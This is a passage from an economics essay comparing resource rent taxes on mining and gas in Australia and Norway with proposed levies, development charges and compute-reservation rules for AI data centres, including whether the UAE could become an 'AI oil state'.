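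Once a company has built a data centre, it cannot move the building. But chips and servers make up about two-thirds of the cost, and the company has to replace them every five years or so. If taxes rise, it can install the next set in another country, an option that a mine owner does not have.

### How a rent tax works

The simplest tax on a resource is a royalty, a percentage of the value of what a company extracts. It is easy to collect, but a company pays it even on a mine that earns no rent. In the earlier example, the $90 mine earns no rent, so a 7.5% royalty, or $6.75 a tonne, could close it.

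A rent tax applies only to income above ordinary cost. Nassios (2026), in *Structural Limits to Resource Rent Taxation*, writes the ideal version as a share of a project's net present value:

tax = τ × Σ (Pₜ × Qₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

τ is the tax rate, P the price, Q the quantity sold, C all costs including construction, r the discount rate and t the year. A project that earns only an ordinary return therefore pays nothing overall.

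A government can get the same result by taxing each year's cash flow and refunding the same share of any loss. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a mine under a 40% tax. The government refunds $40 million, which in effect makes it a silent partner with a 40% share, and the company has put in $60 million of its own money. If the mine later brings in $150 million, the company pays $60 million in tax and keeps $90 million. It has earned 50% on its own money, as it would have without the tax.

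Most governments are reluctant to send large cheques to mining companies. They can instead let a company carry its losses forward with interest, called the uplift, and deduct them from later income. Nassios gives the example of a gas project that costs A$10 billion, with an uplift of 10% a year. After five years without revenue, its owner can deduct A$16.1 billion, and after ten years A$25.9 billion. If investors require a 10% return, the uplift compensates them fairly for waiting. If they require less, it shelters part of the rent from tax.

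### What happened in Australia and Norway

In May 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40% tax on mining rents that would have refunded part of companies' losses. Mining companies paid for a large advertising campaign against it, and the prime minister, Kevin Rudd, lost his job within two months. His successor, Julia Gillard, negotiated a weaker version with BHP, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, the Minerals Resource Rent Tax, which covered only iron ore and coal at an effective rate of 22.5%. It began in July 2012. The budget forecast A$3 billion in the first year, but the tax raised about A$200 million. A new government repealed it in 2014.

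Iron ore prices fell soon after the tax began, but its design was also at fault. Companies could deduct the market value of mines they already owned. A mine that cost $2 billion to build and has future rents worth $8 billion has a market value of about $10 billion, so an owner who deducts the market value deducts the rents as well as the building cost. Companies could also subtract state royalties from what they owed, so when Western Australia raised its royalties, the federal government lost revenue.

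The Petroleum Resource Rent Tax has lasted since 1987. It takes 40% of the profit from extracting oil and gas, after companies have recovered their costs, which are uplifted each year until they are deducted. It worked reasonably well for offshore oil, which needs little processing. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is harder to tax this way because the tax covers extraction but not liquefaction, the cooling that turns gas into a liquid for shipping. One project often does both, so the gas has no market price between the two stages, and companies use a formula to estimate one. If the formula sets the price too low, part of the rent goes untaxed.

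Monique Ryan (2026), an independent member of parliament, points out in *We gave our gas away* that none of Queensland's three LNG plants has ever paid this tax, although they have exported more than A$125 billion of gas. She calls this a catastrophic failure of policy. Large exports without tax payments do not alone prove that, because a rent tax should raise nothing until investors have recovered their costs and earned an ordinary return. Queensland also collected A$1.7 billion in petroleum and gas royalties in 2022–23.

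Nassios has better evidence that the tax falls short. He estimated the yearly rent from the official value of Australia's petroleum reserves. Revenue from the tax rose when prices soared in 2022 and 2023, but it stayed far below 40% of the estimated rent. Since 2023 some LNG projects have had to pay the 40% tax on at least 10% of their extraction revenue, so they pay at least 4% of that revenue. But they can use the leftover deductions in later years, so the change mostly makes them pay sooner.

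Norway charges oil companies 22% company tax and a further 56% petroleum tax. It lets them deduct investment immediately for the petroleum tax and refunds losses. Companies have kept investing despite the combined tax rate of 78% because the state bears a similar share of the cost when a project fails. The state also owns shares in many fields and most of the oil company Equinor, so officials can see what extraction costs. About 95% of Norway's gas leaves by pipeline, which makes it easier to value than Australia's.

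Nassios compared taxes with each industry's gross operating surplus, which is its income after wages and purchases but before depreciation. Australia collected about 15% of this surplus in 2022–23, and Norway collected 48% in 2023. Including Queensland and Western Australian royalties raises Australia's share to about 18%. Some of the remaining gap is due to the high cost of liquefaction plants, which is not deducted from the surplus. Nassios concludes that raising Australia's 40% rate would not solve the problem, and that a tax on whole LNG projects would capture more of the rent.

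### The same tax on ore and on compute

The table applies a 40% rent tax to $100 of ore from a very good mine and $100 of compute in a competitive market, counting an ordinary return as a cost. It also shows a 5% levy on revenue, which works like a royalty.

| | Ore | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $100 |
| Ordinary cost | $40 | $97 |
| Rent | $60 | $3 |
| Revenue from a 40% rent tax | $24 | $1.20 |
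| Left for the owner after the rent tax | $36 | $1.80 |
| Revenue from a 5% levy on sales | $5 | $5 |
| Left for the owner after the levy | $55 | −$2 |

The rent tax raises 20 times as much from the ore as from compute. The country can collect even the $1.20 from compute only if the owner could not earn the same $3 in an untaxed country. The levy raises more from compute than the rent tax does, but it turns a small rent into a loss, so the company would not build unless customers paid more.

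The $97 is a long-run assumption, and 2026 has looked very different. An owner that needs $3.67 for a GPU-hour and rents it out for Ornn's December price of $8.92 has costs of only $41 per $100 of sales. The same rent tax would then raise almost as much from compute as from ore. But most of that surplus is a quasi-rent, which may have disappeared by the time a data centre approved now opens.

A tax on existing data centres could raise money during the shortage without closing them. But it could also make investors fear that the government would take their profits in good years and leave them with the losses in bad ones. A tax with refunds avoids this problem, but it puts a lot of public money at risk. On a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $50 billion, a 40% refund would be $20 billion, most of it for imported chips. The government would earn only an ordinary return on that money if the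 project did.

### Australia's argument about data centres

Australia attracted the second-most data centre investment of any country in 2025, according to AAP's *Senator questions benefits of AI data centre hub boom*. Charlton wants the government to set terms before most of the centres are built. He argues that Australia became one of the world's largest gas exporters without first securing supplies at home, so households and factories paid export prices. The government has since decided to reserve some gas for Australians, but he says the decision came a decade after the damage.

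His "triple lock" would make data centres bring new renewable power, pay their full share of grid costs and reduce demand when the grid is under strain. The government published these as expectations in March 2026. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed mandatory rules under which large data centres would have to supply as much power as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The idea soon met resistance, according to SBS News' *Australia wants more data centres* (2026). PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the prime minister's department, includes a requirement that large data centres impose no net costs on consumers and communities.

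These terms make companies pay costs that would otherwise fall on other people, rather than taxing a rent. That is worth doing even if data centres earn only an ordinary return. The terms may also prevent a different rent, the windfall that owners of existing power stations earn at households' expense if data centres push up the price of electricity before new supply arrives. The comparison with gas is a good one here, because a large new buyer can raise local prices whether or not it makes much profit itself.

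In *We Cannot let Data Centres be a repeat of the Great Gas Scam*, the independent senator David Pocock argues that Australians should receive a direct share of the money from data centres. He reports that Amazon Web Services had income of A$3.4 billion in Australia but taxable income of only A$203 million, and that Microsoft's local data centre company had income of A$1.5 billion and no taxable income. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, reports that he later proposed a 5% levy on data centre revenue, a pause on approvals until there are strict rules, and transitional arrangements to bring existing data centres under those rules. The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* reports that the levy would raise A$500 million, which implies revenue of A$10 billion.

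The levy would take part of any rent a data centre earns, but owners that earn no rent would also pay it. In the earlier break-even calculation, it would raise the price an owner needs from $3.67 to $3.86 a GPU-hour, as much as doubling the price of electricity would. For Amazon's Australian business, the levy would be 5% of A$3.4 billion, or A$170 million, which is 84% of its taxable income.

This taxable income may understate the true profit, because a local company can deduct the cost of new equipment or pay its foreign parent a high price for software and services. Pocock's figures do not distinguish between these causes. Payments to the parent would not reduce a revenue levy, whereas a rent tax would face the same pricing problem as the tax on LNG. But companies could reduce the levy in other ways, such as having a landlord own the building and a foreign company own the chips. The landlord's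 revenue might then be only a quarter of what customers pay for the compute.

Prosper Australia, a group that campaigns for land taxes, proposed in July 2026 that governments charge for the right to develop a data centre. Suppose a field is worth $5 million as farmland and $25 million with building permission and a grid connection. A charge of 75% of the increase would raise $15 million. If the government announces the charge before the developer buys the field, the developer will offer the farmer $10 million instead of $25 million. The developer still spends $25 million in total, so it has no reason to go elsewhere.

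Of the three proposals, this one most directly targets a rent that cannot leave the country, and powered sites are the part of the business most likely to earn a lasting rent. Charlton counts 44 projects seeking 11 gigawatts of power in New South Wales alone, although developers will not build all of them. The charge would raise little where suitable sites are plentiful, and a developer that had already paid the full price for its land would bear the cost itself. Prosper Australia gives a figure of A$11 billion a year for development rights of every kind, but does not estimate how much the charge would collect from data centres.

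The government has not adopted either charge. In November, a parliamentary committee backed both more data centre investment and computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that none of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet. The Point reports that the planned national standards are not expected to apply to existing projects, which may exempt some of the largest.

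### Could a country become an "AI oil state"?

A country with enough compute might hope for more than tax revenue. In *Datacenter Delusions* (2025), Anton Leicht asked whether such a country could sell compute as oil exporters sell oil, and gain similar wealth and influence. He set a rough threshold of about 5% of world supply, the approximate share a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. The threshold for compute could be higher, because exporters have no equivalent of OPEC to coordinate with, or lower, because customers cannot stockpile compute and would feel a cut immediately.

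An exporter with 5% of world supply would lose revenue by holding some of it back. Suppose it switches off half its chips, cutting world supply by 2.5%, and demand falls by 1% for every 2% rise in price. The price would rise by about 5%, and the exporter would lose nearly half its revenue. OPEC, by contrast, had about half of the oil market in the 1970s and could later sell the oil it held back.

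Unlike Saudi Arabia with its oil, a compute exporter would also have to buy new chips every five years from a foreign company whose government could refuse an export licence. Leicht points out that if the exporter restricted the supply of compute too openly, its allies might stop selling it chips. He thinks its lasting advantage would instead be its ability to get chips running quickly when richer countries lack power or face local opposition.

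Leicht considered the United Arab Emirates (UAE) the best candidate. In May 2025 the UAE reached a deal with the United States to import large numbers of Nvidia chips, many of them for G42, an Emirati AI company. He projected that the country could have the equivalent of two million H100s through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5–10% of the world's compute. He expected the European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's projects to have about 2% between them in early 2027.

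The UAE's position now looks weaker than in that best case. In November 2025 the American government approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Even if each did the work of ten H100s, that would be less than a fifth of two million H100s. American companies with data centres in the UAE have their own licences, though. The rest of the world is also building faster. Five American companies are due to invest $755 billion in 2026, and 5% of that is $38 billion, or about 7% of the UAE's GDP before the war.

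The war with Iran has done more damage to the strategy. The UAE's main attractions were cheap energy, plenty of money and fast construction, but in Carnegie's longer war scenario it fell from first to sixth of the ten countries. A customer that wants reliable compute also has to consider whether missiles or a blockade could interrupt service or deliveries of new chips.

The UAE can still afford to build data centres because it has oil rent to spend, but that does not mean the data centres will earn rent. If they earn an ordinary return, the UAE will do about as well on average as it would with other investments of similar risk, but more of its wealth will depend on AI and on peace in the Gulf. Norway puts its oil money into a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies outside Norway, so a bad decade for one industry or region does limited harm. The UAE's state investment company MGX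 has also bought shares in OpenAI, which could give it part of any rent from AI models, unless the price it paid already included that rent.

### Reasons to host data centres that don't depend on rent

Secure access is the best of these reasons, but only for some uses. Leicht's examples are confidential data, systems that run power grids or financial markets, and factory equipment that needs very fast answers. A country can estimate how much compute these uses need and build that much at home, even at a higher cost. He is more doubtful about running all of a country's AI domestically. It would be expensive, and the country would still have to import new chips and models.

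The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* also warns against equating data centres on Australian soil with sovereignty, since only the United States and China develop the most advanced models. A foreign company could stop offering a model in Sydney while the servers there kept running. An agreement that guarantees access to the model may therefore protect Australia better than another data centre.

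The committee's proposal to reserve compute could help in a shortage. Suppose a data centre must offer 5% of its hours to local researchers and start-ups at its break-even price of $3.67 an hour. In a balanced market, this would cost the owner nothing. At the B200 prices of December 2026, they would save $3–5 an hour. The rule would work like a small rent tax paid in compute, although developers would consider the lost profit when choosing a country.

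In *Data centres*, Menezes (2026), an economist at the University of Queensland, argues that local industry can gain too, because he expects software and cybersecurity companies to gather near good digital infrastructure and attract skilled workers. Charlton compares data centres with railways, which people remember for the industries they made possible. But many AI services can be used from much further away than a railway can. An Australian hospital, for example, can use a data centre in Singapore. The gains to local industry are therefore a reason to host data centres only to the extent that they depend on distance or local law. The claim about skilled workers is more plausible for companies that also bring research teams.

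Data centres can help pay for a better grid. Charlton says technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and a large, reliable customer makes a new wind or solar farm easier to finance. The benefit depends on the rules. A data centre that buys enough solar power to match its annual use still needs other power at night, and a company may sign a contract with a solar farm that somebody would have built anyway. Pocock wants rules that prevent the second problem.

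Without such rules, hosting can be costly. The market monitor for America's PJM grid attributed 63% of one year's surge in capacity prices, or more than $9 billion, to data centres. In Ireland, data centres used 23% of all electricity in 2025, and Dublin had earlier frozen new connections. Australian data centres use only about 2% of the power in the main national market, so the government still has time to act. Water could also be a problem in some places. Sydney Water estimates that by 2035 data centres could need the equivalent of about a quarter of the city's current drinking water supply.

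Charlton also hopes that hosting data centres will give Australia influence over how companies train AI and make it safe. Pocock calls such promises of leverage unrealistic. A government has bargaining power if companies badly need its sites and cannot easily find others, as is the case for some during the present shortage. It has much less if several countries offer similar land and electricity, and it loses most of its leverage if it approves projects before agreeing the conditions.

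Investment in data centres does less for the local economy than its size suggests. Menezes estimates that a 200-megawatt data centre costs $7.8 billion, including $5.6 billion for GPUs. Australia imports the GPUs, so most of the money leaves the country immediately. Charlton blames imported server racks for Australia's first trade deficit in ten years, in early 2026. Construction temporarily employs thousands of people, but a finished site typically has only 200–300 permanent staff, or roughly one for every $30 million invested.

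Menezes therefore warns Australian states not to compete for data centres with tax concessions, which mostly move projects from one state to another. The state tax incentives in Carnegie's American example were worth $338 million, or about $1.4 million for each of the site's 250 permanent jobs.
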